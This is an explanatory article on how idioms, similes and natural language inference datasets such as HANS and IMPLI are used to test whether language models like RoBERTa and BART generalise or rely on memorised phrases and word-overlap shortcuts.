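# Idioms and similes as a test of whether language models generalise beyond their training data

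## What are idioms, similes and natural language inference?

Idioms and similes are common forms of figurative language, which is wording whose intended meaning differs from its literal meaning. Researchers use both to test language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to continue or classify new text. A model can do well on a test because it has already seen the phrases in it, and a high score alone doesn't show whether it has. Speakers usually learn an idiom whole, but they can make up a simile on the spot and still be understood. This difference helps researchers separate what a model remembers from what it can work out.

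### Idioms

An idiom is a conventional phrase whose words do not fully give its meaning. "Kick the bucket" means to die, but a learner of English could not work that out from knowing "kick" and "bucket". Idioms lack compositionality. An expression is compositional if a listener can work out its meaning from the meanings of its parts and the way they fit together, as with "kick the ball". *Multiword Expressions and Lexicalism* (Findlay, 2017) likens idioms to dictionary entries because they look just as arbitrary and speakers have to learn them. Yet the words in an idiom still behave grammatically like separate words. The past tense of "take the biscuit" is "took the biscuit", not "take the biscuit-ed".

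"Not compositional" is too blunt as a definition, because in some idioms each word carries part of the idiomatic meaning. Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994), in *Idioms*, separated these from phrases like "kick the bucket". In "pull strings", "pull" means exploit and "strings" means personal connections. In "spill the beans", "spill" means divulge and "beans" means secrets. The two kinds of idiom also differ grammatically. Findlay points out that "strings were pulled" keeps its idiomatic sense, while "the bucket was kicked" has only its literal meaning.

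Even so, "spill the beans" is only partly transparent. Once you know that it means revealing a secret, it is easy to match the words to the meaning, but it is much harder to guess beforehand that beans are secrets. Psychologists measure this with ratings. Nordmann and Jambazova (2016), in *Normative data for idiomatic expressions*, asked Bulgarian speakers to rate Bulgarian idioms on seven-point scales, and asked English speakers to rate word-for-word translations such as "I step on the lion's tail". One scale measured decomposability, or how far the literal meanings of the words contribute to the figurative one. Although the raters could see each idiom's definition when they used this scale, the English speakers gave an average of 2.54, against 3.18 from the Bulgarians. The two groups differ in more than their familiarity with the idioms, but within each group, too, more familiar idioms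 tended to get higher decomposability ratings. Raters also agreed poorly with one another. Which idioms count as "transparent" therefore depends partly on who rates them.

Many idioms can also be used literally. For example, "saw the light" is idiomatic in "After another explanation, I finally saw the light" but literal in "I saw the light of the sun through the trees". Both examples come from *MAGPIE* (Haagsma, Bos and Nissim, 2020), which uses the term "potentially idiomatic expressions" for such phrases in either sense. The *MAGPIE Corpus* contains 56,622 instances of 1,756 idioms, labelled by paid online annotators. A program that always replaces an idiom with its dictionary definition will fail on the literal instances, so a test that includes them requires some attention to the surrounding sentence.

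### Similes

A simile figuratively compares one thing, the topic, to another, the vehicle, with respect to some property. *It's not Rocket Science* (Chakrabarty, Choi and Shwartz, 2021), a study of figurative language in short stories, gives the example "He feels like a high mountain lake without a wind stirring it." The topic is "he", the vehicle is the lake, and the property is calmness. The simile is implicit because the property is not stated. An explicit version would be "He feels calm, like a high mountain lake."

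The same researchers created their implicit similes by searching a collection of self-published novels for patterns such as "as calm as" and deleting the adjective. The similes no longer stated the property, but the researchers had a record of what it had been.

To interpret a simile, a reader looks for something true of the vehicle that could also be true of the topic. If a house (the topic) is like Antarctica (the vehicle), it is probably cold. The reader has to ignore facts about Antarctica that don't fit a house, such as its size and its penguins. A reader can do this without having seen the phrase before, but needs some knowledge of the world. For example, "like a street-bought Rolex" suggests something cheap or fake only to a reader who knows that Rolexes sold in the street are often counterfeit.

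Chakrabarty and colleagues class both idioms and similes as non-compositional. This is only loosely true of similes, since "lake" in a simile still means a lake, and the reader has to supply the missing property. The two forms also overlap. "As right as rain" has the form of a simile, but English speakers learn it as a stock phrase, and Stowe, Utama and Gurevych (2022) count it as an idiom in *IMPLI*, a dataset of idioms and metaphors. For testing a model, the important distinction is between stock and fresh expressions, which usually, but not always, matches the one between idioms and similes.

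### Natural language inference

Researchers need some way to check whether a model has understood a sentence, and one of the most popular is natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognising textual entailment. The model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The usual version has three labels. Take the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their annotators as an example:

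- "There are animals outdoors" is an **entailment**: given the premise, it is definitely true.
- "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is **neutral**: it might be true.
- "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a **contradiction**: it is definitely false.

This is entailment by common sense rather than formal logic, and the label can depend on whether both sentences are about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both sentences are about the same boat. Otherwise the pair is neutral. Bowman and colleagues avoided most such ambiguity by having both sentences describe the same photograph.

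A figurative pair puts the figure of speech in the premise and its meaning in the hypothesis. In test pairs from *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Chakrabarty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021), the premise describes an ordinary citizen coming to power in a certain way as "like a green moon". This entails the hypothesis that such a rise is "unprecedented". If "unprecedented" is replaced with "common", the premise no longer entails the hypothesis.

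Those pairs use a two-label version of the task, which merges neutral and contradiction into a single label, non-entailment. Stowe and colleagues do the same, and one of their examples suggests why this is convenient. A man stuck in bed, "which is his hard cheese", is having bad luck, so replacing "hard cheese" with "bad luck" gives an entailment. The same replacement in a sentence about Swiss hard cheeses produces the claim that people sometimes refer to the cheeses as bad luck, which the original clearly does not entail. With two labels, nobody has to decide whether the original contradicts that claim or is neutral towards it.

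### The large datasets

Three collections of sentence pairs supply most of the training material in this area. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), from Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs. About 2,500 online workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more people independently chose a label. At least three of the five labels matched in 98% of these cases, and the majority choice became the "gold" label, which counts as correct. The captions are mostly plain descriptions of scenes, so SNLI contains little figurative language for a model to learn from.

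Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built the Multi-Genre corpus (MNLI, or MultiNLI) to cover more kinds of English than captions. Its 433,000 pairs draw on ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government documents. The training set contains only five of them. A "matched" test covers those five, and a "mismatched" test covers the other five to check whether a model can handle unfamiliar kinds of text. Their best early model scored 72.3% on the matched test and 72.1% on the mismatched test, so unfamiliar genres barely lowered its accuracy. The same model scored only 60.7% on SNLI's captions. MNLI contains some figurative language, such as "a bang-up job" in a telephone call.

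The third collection, *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), adds explanations of SNLI's labels, which workers wrote in their own words. One example pairs a description of a man leaning over a pickup truck with the hypothesis that a man is touching a truck. The explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

SNLI and MNLI predate today's large language models, but researchers still use them. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, uses both to study how these models perform on NLI.

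### Models, training and scores

RoBERTa, which Facebook released in 2019, learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides, and researchers usually adapt it to output a label. Google's T5 takes text as input and produces text as output, so it answers an NLI question by writing the label. GPT-type models, the kind behind most chatbots, learn to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it, and people can give them a task by describing it.

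All of them start with pretraining, training on a very large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, such as the pairs in MNLI. Researchers can also skip fine-tuning and give the task in a prompt, either with a few worked examples ("few-shot") or with none ("zero-shot").

Whatever the method, the test examples have to be different from the ones the model learned from. Dataset builders therefore divide their material into a training set, a smaller development set for adjusting the system, and a test set for the final score. SNLI's test set has 10,000 pairs, and no caption appears in more than one of the three parts. In some figurative datasets, the test idioms are also kept out of the training set, so that the model cannot score by recalling them from fine-tuning.

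A model overfits when it learns its training examples so closely that it does much worse on new ones. One of the simple word-based classifiers Bowman and colleagues tried got 99.7% of the training pairs right but 78.2% of the test pairs.

A score means little without something to compare it to. The lower reference point is the chance level, which is about 33% when guessing among three equally common labels. If neutral and contradiction are merged into "non-entailment", a program that always gives that answer gets about 66% on SNLI, so 66% would be a respectable result with three labels but worthless with two. The upper reference point is the human baseline, the score that people get on the same items. On SNLI, individual annotators matched the gold label 89.0% of the time, though this figure is slightly inflated because each annotator's own vote helped to decide the gold label.

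An annotation artefact is an accidental pattern in a dataset that lets a model find the answer without the skill the test is meant to measure. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced several to the habits of workers who had to invent hypotheses quickly. To contradict a caption, the workers added "not" or "nobody", or wrote that the person was sleeping. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose, such as a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family". No single example is wrong, but over thousands of them the word "nobody" starts to predict the label.

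The standard check is a partial-input baseline, a model trained and tested on only part of each item. Gururangan and colleagues gave a basic text classifier only the hypotheses, and it got 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MNLI. Always choosing the most common label would get about 35%. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), a model without the premises clearly beat that strategy on six of ten NLI datasets.

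A high score here shows that a model could ignore the premise, but not that models given the premise do ignore it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found that such models use the premise in many of the cases where the hypothesis alone misleads.

A low hypothesis-only score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) demonstrates this with an artificial dataset that contains every SNLI hypothesis three times, once per label, with the label itself as the premise. A model given only the hypotheses cannot beat chance, but a model also given the premises can read off the answer. Real data has milder versions of this problem. The paper's hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding only the last noun of the premise raised that to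 74.6%, although a human reader can learn almost nothing from a word like "camera" about whether a boy is crying.

Without the premise, it is harder to write a correct explanation than to pick the right label. Camburu and colleagues trained two models on the hypotheses alone. On the first 100 test items, one model picked the right label for 66, and the other wrote a correct explanation for about seven.

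## Why would an unfamiliar expression reveal overfitting?

Suppose a model has to choose between two meanings for each of 100 idioms, and it gets 82 right. Two different kinds of model could produce that score. Model A has learned 71 of the idioms from its training text. It gets 95% of those right and guesses on the other 29, getting half of them right. Its expected score is 0.71 × 95% + 0.29 × 50%, or about 82%. Model B works out each meaning from the words and the sentence, and is right 82% of the time whether or not the idiom was in its training text.

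| | Familiar idioms | Unfamiliar idioms | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 50% | 82% |
| Model B | 82% | 82% | 82% |

The overall score doesn't distinguish A from B, and a test of well-known idioms alone would put A ahead by 13 points. Only the unfamiliar idioms show that A can't work out the meaning of an idiom it hasn't memorised. Even 29 of them are usually enough to show this, because A would get 14 or 15 right and B about 24, a gap that luck would rarely produce.

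A model can get a phrase from its training data right by either remembering its meaning or interpreting it, but it can only interpret a new phrase. A model that has overfitted should therefore do much worse on new phrases.

This test works only if the tester knows which phrases are new to the model. If A had seen half of the supposedly new idioms, it would score about 72% on them and look like a slightly weaker version of B. The new phrases also shouldn't be harder for other reasons, such as odder surrounding sentences, and human scores on the same items help to check this. Finally, someone who doesn't know the phrase must have some way to work out the answer. That was mostly possible with the literal sentences in earlier tests of the same kind, but it often isn't with idioms.

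### Earlier tests with literal sentences

In *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) made hypotheses by replacing one word or short phrase in premises from SNLI's training set. Changing a man's saxophone to an electric guitar gave a contradiction, and changing "very sad" to "very unhappy" gave an entailment. Every replacement word occurred in the training set. After online workers checked the results, 8,193 pairs remained. Estimated human accuracy on these pairs was 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set.

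Three systems trained on SNLI scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on the original test and between 51.9% and 65.6% on the new one. Adding MNLI to their training data helped, but the best score on the new test was still only 74.9%.

The most telling result concerns ESIM, the strongest of the three systems. For each pair of swapped words in the contradictions, Glockner and colleagues counted how many contradictions in the training data had contained the same pair:

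| Earlier contradictions with the same word pair | ESIM's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.2% |
| 1–4 | 70.6% |
| 5–9 | 91.4% |
| 10–49 | 92.1% |
| 50–99 | 97.5% |
| 100 or more | 98.5% |

ESIM's results resemble Model A's. It was almost perfect on pairs it had seen often, but not far above chance (33% with three labels) on pairs it had never seen. How often a pair appeared in training may not fully explain the results, since the systems also did worse on words with similar meanings, such as the names of countries.

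In the test set, 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would have beaten every system in the study. Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main test. It is more useful for showing what kind of mistake the systems made. ESIM got 99.7% of the synonym pairs right, but the researchers suspected that it was responding to how many words the two sentences shared, not to the synonyms.

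McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this suspicion with a dataset called HANS. It targets three shortcuts that a model might pick up from MNLI:

- The premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- The premise entails any unbroken stretch of its words. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
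- The premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn such rules, because 2,158 pairs in the training set fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 go against it. In HANS the two kinds are equally common, because it contains 1,000 pairs from each of 30 sentence templates, half of which fit the rules and half of which break them.

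Four systems were trained on MNLI, including BERT, the pretrained model on which Facebook based RoBERTa. All four were almost always right when the correct answer was entailment, but they mostly scored below 10% when it was non-entailment. BERT got 84% on MNLI's own test, yet it never recognised that "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer called the judge".

These scores are more informative than Model A's 50%. A model guessing at random would get about half of the two-label questions right, so a score near zero means the model is consistently applying a wrong rule. People found HANS fairly hard too: online workers averaged 76%, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so they were probably not using the shortcuts.

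Newer designs did not immediately fix the problem. On Glockner's test, the system in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) scored 65.1%, about the same as ESIM. For HANS, McCoy and colleagues tried changing the training data instead, adding 30,000 examples to MNLI that followed the HANS templates but did not repeat any HANS sentence. All the systems then did very well, although the one that ignores word order still failed where word order mattered.

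It is less clear what the systems had learned from the extra examples. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the added data, BERT handled some of those types well but scored 0% on passive sentences where the right answer was entailment. It had seen many passives with the opposite answer and may have learned to give that answer for all of them. All of these systems date from 2019 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

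### Overfitting or missing knowledge?

The HANS result is convincing because BERT probably had the information it needed. In other tests it could distinguish the subject of a sentence from the object, but after training on MNLI it did not use this distinction to decide whether one sentence entails another.

Glockner's result is more ambiguous. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, scored 83.5%, so part of what the other systems lacked was knowledge, for example that lemonade is not a kind of beer.

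A reader cannot work out the meaning of an opaque idiom such as "kick the bucket" from its words. If a model misinterprets an idiom that was not in its training data, the error may show only a gap in its vocabulary. This is a serious objection to using idioms to test for overfitting.

People have the same gaps. O'Reilly, Onysko and colleagues (2025), in *High ceilings and ingenuine allies*, gave 94 Canadian students, all native English speakers, a selection from 100 difficult idioms without any context. The students said they knew the idiom in 47% of cases. When asked to write down the meanings, they averaged 72% on the idioms they thought they knew and less than 50% on the rest. Model A shows roughly the same pattern, but it would be odd to say that the students had overfitted to English. A drop on unfamiliar idioms is a reason to suspect overfitting only if people who don't know those idioms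 can still work out the answer.

Sometimes the words even suggest the wrong meaning. In English, someone who is "over the hill" is past their best. The German phrase "über den Berg" is almost the same word for word, but it describes someone who has got through the worst. The English idiom draws on the climber's tiredness and the German one on the achievement, and a reader can't work out which is meant from the words alone.

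Other idioms are easier to work out. A reader who has never heard "throw the baby out with the bathwater" can guess that it means losing something valuable while getting rid of something unwanted. Test builders already know the meaning, which makes it hard for them to judge how easily others could guess it, so it is safer to try the idiom on people who don't know it.

### How people interpret idioms they don't know

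Cooper (1999), in *Processing of Idioms by L2 Learners of English*, asked non-native speakers to think aloud while they worked out the meanings of common idioms. The study had 18 participants with five first languages and used 20 idioms, each in a context of one or two sentences, according to Obern (2015), *Processing of American Idioms by Native Speakers of Brazilian Portuguese*, which repeated it on a smaller scale. One sentence described Robert as "robbing the cradle" by dating a sixteen-year-old. A participant reasoned from babies sleeping in cradles to stealing a child from its mother, and then to dating a very young person.

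Chakrabarty and colleagues cite this study as showing that guesses from context succeeded 57% of the time and guesses from literal meaning 22%. Khoshhal and Hassasskhah (2017) interpret the 57% the same way in *The Effect of Explicit Teaching of Idioms on Strategy Choice*.

However, Cooper's 57% for context may be its share of all correct answers rather than how often it worked. Aljabri (2024), in *Understanding EFL Students' Processing of Idiomatic Expressions Out of Context*, ran a similar study and reported each strategy's share of the correct answers. If Cooper did the same, some of context's lead would come from how often people tried it. On the ten idioms that Obern reused, guesses from context made up 29% of the strategies that Cooper's participants used, and literal meaning made up 15%.

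On either reading, people often worked out an idiom when the sentence contained clues to its meaning. Some sentences contained strong clues, such as the one for "green thumb", which said that Jennifer could keep any plant alive. The participants may also have already known some of the idioms, or an equivalent in their own language.

Context did not make every idiom easy. Cooper's participants had the most trouble with "a chip on one's shoulder", which Obern considers the only fully opaque idiom of the ten. The sentence they saw it in was about a boy who often got into fights. On a scale from 1 for a wrong answer to 3 for a correct one, they averaged 1.67 for this idiom, compared with 2.78 for "a big mouth".

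Aljabri gave 20 Saudi students of English 20 idioms with no context, and only 28% of their answers were correct. Almost all of them failed on "see eye to eye", where the average score was 1.05 on the same scale. Cooper's participants, who saw that idiom in a sentence, averaged 2.17. The two groups differed in other ways, so the missing context may not account for the whole gap.

Putting the idiom in a sentence partly answers the objection that a model may simply not know it. Not knowing an idiom excuses a wrong answer when the idiom stands alone, but much less so when a person who doesn't know it either could work out its meaning from the rest of the sentence.

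### What idioms and similes can each test

An opaque idiom with no context can show whether a model has learned the phrase, but not whether it can interpret anything. When the context is informative, an idiom the model hasn't met tests whether it can infer the meaning from that context. If the idiom is also fairly transparent, it tests whether the model can use the meanings of the words as well. If the model already knows the idiom, a right answer is little evidence of either skill.

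Fresh similes, unlike stock ones such as "as right as rain", avoid much of the problem because they have no set meaning that a model might not have learned. To interpret a house that is "like Antarctica", a reader only has to find the shared property, coldness.

A tester can check separately whether a model has the facts that a simile depends on. If a model fails on "like a street-bought Rolex", the tester can ask it whether Rolexes sold in the street are usually genuine. A model that gets this wrong lacks the fact. If it answers correctly, it has the fact but didn't apply it to the simile, which is much closer to BERT's failure on HANS.

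A model can also get the right answer by association alone. "Antarctica" and "cold" often appear near each other in ordinary text, so a model could choose "cold" over "hot" without comparing Antarctica to a house. To rule this out, the test should use a wrong option that people also associate with the vehicle (here, Antarctica). "Remote" would work better than "hot" if the story makes clear that the house is in the middle of a city.

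### Three grades of novelty

"Unfamiliar" can mean several things, and each rules out a different kind of recall.

A held-out expression is one that researchers kept out of the fine-tuning data, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did with the idioms and similes in their story test. But a correct answer may still come from pretraining. "A slap on the wrist" is common enough in English that a large model's pretraining data almost certainly included it, probably with an explanation. The retraining experiment with HANS also suggests that new sentences are a weak test of generalisation if they follow a pattern that appeared thousands of times in the training data.

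A newly written expression is a figure of speech that someone composed for the test, as in the dataset Fig-QA. People can understand it, but it probably doesn't occur in the pretraining text, so a model can't rely on recalling the exact phrase unless its training data includes the test itself. That becomes harder to rule out once the test is online. Similar phrases could also still help the model. For example, someone who writes "as useful as a chocolate kettle" may have half-remembered the established "chocolate teapot", and a model that has learned the established phrase needs to generalise very little to understand the new one.

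An invented expression such as "to salt the ladder" looks like an established idiom, but nobody uses it. It has no conventional meaning that a model could have memorised, so there is no correct interpretation unless the context supplies one. In "After months of arguing, they finally salted the ladder and signed the contract", most readers would gather that the two sides came to an agreement, and a model that gives the same interpretation must have used the rest of the sentence. Without context, the best answer is that the phrase has no known meaning, and the test is whether a model gives that answer or makes up a definition.

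## How do NLI systems trained on ordinary text handle figurative sentences?

Two studies, from 2021 and 2022, tested whether models trained on MNLI, which is mostly literal, could also handle pairs built around similes, metaphors and idioms. Both used RoBERTa, a model from 2019, so their scores are out of date, but the studies still show how much a score depends on how researchers write the wrong answers. RoBERTa-large, the larger of the model's two versions, got 88% of one set of figurative pairs right and 35% of another.

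### Similes and metaphors with swapped antonyms

For *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, Chakrabarty and colleagues reused collections of plain sentences that people had already rewritten figuratively. The similes came from 150 literal sentences posted on two Reddit forums, each with two rewrites. For example, "a basement that looked dangerously claustrophobic" became one that "looked like a freight elevator".

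The researchers used each simile as a premise and the plain sentence as its hypothesis, which gave 300 entailments. To make 300 non-entailments, they replaced the key word of each hypothesis with its antonym. In the "green moon" pair, for example, "unprecedented" became "common". They replaced the words by hand because automatic replacement often produced ungrammatical sentences.

They built 613 metaphor pairs in the same way. A metaphor uses a word for something it does not literally fit, and here that word was always a verb. For example, a tax cut that would "help" the economy became one that would "fertilize" it. The metaphorical sentence entailed the version with the original verb but not the version with that verb's antonym.

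Three systems trained on MNLI were then tested. The simplest, a bag-of-words model, averages numerical representations of the words in each sentence and ignores their order. InferSent, an older neural network, takes word order into account but processes the two sentences separately. RoBERTa-large processes both sentences together.

| Model | Similes | Metaphors |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 51.17% | 54.81% |
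| InferSent | 55.01% | 65.75% |
| RoBERTa-large | 85.47% | 88.09% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The bag-of-words model did little better because the right and wrong hypotheses differ by only a word or so. Both share about the same number of words with the premise, so counting shared words doesn't help. To match RoBERTa, a model has to connect the figure of speech to the word that changed.

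The study also tested irony, where speakers usually mean the opposite of what they say. RoBERTa scored even higher on two irony sets, but those scores are much less informative because always answering "non-entailment" would have done about as well or better. RoBERTa got 94.76% on 4,762 ironic messages paired with their intended meanings, but every pair was a non-entailment, so that answer would have scored 100%. On a second set, of 2,000 pairs, RoBERTa got 93.42%, and that answer would have got 93.35%. On a third set, which asked whether the writer of a tweet was being ironic and had roughly equal numbers of each label, RoBERTa scored 52.81%.

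### What RoBERTa got right and wrong

One simile describes a face "turning like a ripening tomato", and RoBERTa correctly labelled it as entailing that the face is turning red. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate ripening tomatoes with redness. That association would be enough to get this item right, and a similar one would be enough for the house that is "like Antarctica".

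Chakrabarty and colleagues found that RoBERTa often failed when a simile depended on physical or visual knowledge. For example, it did not infer that a family found "lying like gray slabs of cement" were unconscious. Cement has no particular association with unconsciousness, so a reader has to picture how a slab lies, heavy and still, and apply that to people.

RoBERTa made mistakes on unconventional metaphors. It accepted that fame which "kindled her ego" had increased it, but rejected the inference that a night sky that "flurried" with a bombardment was "doused" with it. One would expect this pattern from a model that relies on memory, because a dictionary may well list the figurative sense of "kindle", while few writers have ever used "flurried" this way.

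The evidence for the pattern is thin, though. The study gives examples of conventional and unconventional metaphors but doesn't report accuracy for each kind, and some of the examples are doubtful. A sky "doused" with a bombardment is hardly a literal description. RoBERTa also predicted that things "effaced" when they hit the ground are "remembered", an error that is hard to explain by an unusual metaphor.

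### Why antonyms make the items easy

When the only wrong hypothesis is the opposite of the right one, a model just has to tell whether the figure of speech is favourable or unfavourable. "Fertilize" and "help" have good associations, while "harm" does not. A model can use these associations to get both pairs right without working out what it would mean to fertilize an economy. "The tax cut will modernise the economy" would be a harder wrong hypothesis, because it is also favourable but doesn't follow from the premise. Chakrabarty and colleagues mostly avoided neutral hypotheses of this kind, because swapping words to create them easily produces incoherent sentences.

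The researchers raise a similar worry about their irony pairs. Many of these contain direct opposites, such as "flattering" and "disgusting", and the researchers suggest that RoBERTa may have got the answer from the opposites alone.

An antonym can also make the hypothesis sound odd, as in the non-entailed "The smell of smoke took off on the delinquent". If odd sentences are more common among the non-entailments, a model could predict the label from the oddness alone, without using the premise. A hypothesis-only baseline would have measured this, but the study doesn't report one.

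### IMPLI's harder wrong answers

Stowe and colleagues built *IMPLI* partly because they found these antonym pairs too easy. They started with MAGPIE and two other collections of sentences that label each idiom as figurative or literal. They looked up the idioms in online dictionaries, and two graduate students in linguistics corrected the definitions until each was accurate and could grammatically replace its idiom. This produced 697 definitions.

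A program then replaced the idioms in the sentences with their definitions, such as "hard cheese" with "bad luck". This produced entailments when the idiom was used figuratively and non-entailments when it was used literally. For example, "There's a marina down in the docks" does not entail "There's a marina down under scrutiny".

The students also invented false definitions that would seem reasonable to someone who had never heard the idiom. They defined "man of the cloth" as "tailor" and "come clean" as "bathe". The program put these "adversarial definitions" into figurative sentences to make more non-entailments.

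In samples of 100 pairs created by automatic substitution, the intended label was right for 88% of the idiom entailments and 90% of the idiom non-entailments.

The students wrote a smaller set of pairs by hand. For non-entailments, they kept as much of the original wording as possible while removing the figurative meaning. For example, they paired "The old girl finally kicked the bucket" with "The girl kicked the bucket on the right". They also made some antonym pairs, such as "Alison makes the grade for Scotland" and "Alison fails for Scotland". *IMPLI* has 24,029 automatic pairs and 1,831 handmade ones, including some for metaphors.

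Stowe and colleagues trained both versions of RoBERTa on MNLI five times each and averaged the results:

| Type of pair | Correct label | Pairs | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Idioms, automatic** | | | | |
| Definition in a figurative sentence | Entailment | 16,652 | 84.8% | 86.6% |
| Definition in a literal sentence | Non-entailment | 886 | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| Adversarial definition | Non-entailment | 6,116 | 40.9% | 41.8% |
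| **Idioms, handmade** | | | | |
| Paraphrase | Entailment | 532 | 89.0% | 88.9% |
| Antonym | Non-entailment | 375 | 77.1% | 77.7% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | Non-entailment | 254 | 31.1% | 34.8% |
| **Metaphors, automatic** | | | | |
| Literal replacement | Entailment | 375 | 94.7% | 93.6% |
| **Metaphors, handmade** | | | | |
| Paraphrase | Entailment | 388 | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | Non-entailment | 282 | 81.8% | 84.0% |

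Two sizes of RoBERTa scored 87.8% and 89.9% on MNLI's own test, and they recognised correct paraphrases of idioms about as reliably. They were much worse at rejecting incorrect paraphrases, unless those contained an antonym. The larger version was hardly better with idioms than the smaller one.

The adversarial definitions are a harsh test, because someone who has never heard "man of the cloth" might well guess "tailor" too. A wrong answer may show only that the model doesn't know the idiom. Pairs like the marina example are a fairer test, since nobody needs to know an idiom to see that a marina in the docks is not under scrutiny. RoBERTa-base still got only 53.9% of these pairs right, close to chance.

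### Word overlap

RoBERTa's results with idioms look like a milder version of BERT's on HANS. A bias towards answering "entailment" when two sentences share most of their words would explain both. Most pairs in *IMPLI* do share most of their words, because one sentence was made from the other by changing little besides the figurative phrase.

Stowe and colleagues counted the single-character changes needed to turn one sentence of a pair into the other. *IMPLI*'s non-entailments needed very few, and RoBERTa often misclassified the most similar pairs. Only about a tenth of the automatic non-entailments have the wrong label, which is too few to explain scores as low as 40.9%.

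In a later experiment, reported in *No Context Needed*, Cheng and Bhat estimated the bias more directly. They used BART, trained on MNLI and on *IMPLI*'s automatic pairs, and replaced the idioms with random strings so that the model could no longer recognise them. On the handmade pairs, it still answered "entailment" for 83% of the entailments and 78% of the non-entailments without antonyms. Its answers must therefore have depended largely on the rest of the wording.

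Cheng and Bhat also tried the reverse, deleting the words the two sentences shared and leaving little more than the idiom and its replacement. BART's accuracy on the same non-entailments rose from 34.65% to 53.94%, while its accuracy on entailments fell from 96.78% to 87.50%. They take this as a sign that such models make poor use of context. But the deletion also removes the word overlap, so the shortcut explains the result at least as well.

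Overlap can't fully explain RoBERTa's scores, however. The antonym pairs also share many words, and RoBERTa-base got 77.1% of them right. It got 81.8% of the metaphor non-entailments right, although the students had kept those close to the original wording too, as in "The gun kicked back into my shoulder" and "The mule kicked back into my shoulder". Stowe and colleagues suggest that metaphors are easier because they are so common that the models have probably seen the same or similar ones in training. The idiom and metaphor pairs come from different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the idioms caused some difficulty of their own.

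### Does training on some idioms help with others?

RoBERTa may have scored low because MNLI contains few idioms, so the model had little chance to learn how to treat them. Stowe and colleagues tested this explanation by adding idiom pairs to the training data.

The researchers divided the pairs into ten groups, or folds, keeping all the pairs for each idiom in the same fold. They kept one fold for testing, so none of the test idioms appeared in the added pairs, and gradually added the other folds to MNLI, measuring the accuracy of RoBERTa-base as the training data grew. They ran the experiment with all the added pairs, with only the entailments and with only the non-entailments.

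The researchers expected the model to do badly, because knowing what one idiom means is little help in understanding another. The extra training brought only small gains. Even the model's best accuracy on the non-entailments was only slightly above chance.

RoBERTa could have learned both the meanings of particular idioms and how idioms work in general from the added pairs. Knowing that "hard cheese" means bad luck does not help with a different idiom, such as "man of the cloth". It should help with new idioms to know that a familiar phrase may be literal or figurative, that the rest of the sentence usually shows which, and that two sentences can share nearly all their words without one entailing the other. The small gains therefore suggest that RoBERTa learned little of this general knowledge.

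That conclusion is safer for some pairs than for others. The general lessons are almost enough to judge the marina pair, but a reader couldn't use them to work out whether a man of the cloth is a tailor or a clergyman. The experiment has a single score for all non-entailments, and adversarial definitions make up 6,116 of the 7,002 automatic ones. The low score may therefore mostly reflect idioms whose meanings the model hadn't learned.

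It would also have helped to test the model on new sentences containing idioms from its training data. Without that test, the experiment can't show whether a model that does badly on held-out idioms has learned only the idioms it was trained on or has learned very little at all.

Stowe and colleagues conclude that language models are "inherently limited" in representing some figurative language. This is a lot to infer from one small model, and a result from the following year counts against it. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *IEKG*, collected 56,315 statements about 1,229 idioms, describing for example what the person in the idiom wants or how they are likely to feel. They trained BART to fill in the blanks in such statements and in the idioms' definitions. They also fine-tuned it on equal numbers of *IMPLI*'s automatic entailments and non-entailments, and then tested it on the handmade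 idiom pairs:

| BART's training before the *IMPLI* pairs | Entailments | Antonym pairs | Other non-entailments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI only | 96.21% | 81.33% | 35.04% |
| MNLI, then idiom statements | 96.02% | 77.07% | 68.11% |
| Idiom statements, then MNLI | 97.53% | 81.28% | 32.81% |

Training BART on the idiom statements after MNLI almost doubled its accuracy on the hardest non-entailments. Its accuracy on entailments hardly changed, so it was not simply answering "non-entailment" more often. The benefit disappeared when MNLI came last, perhaps because MNLI taught the model to rely again on words shared by the premise and hypothesis.

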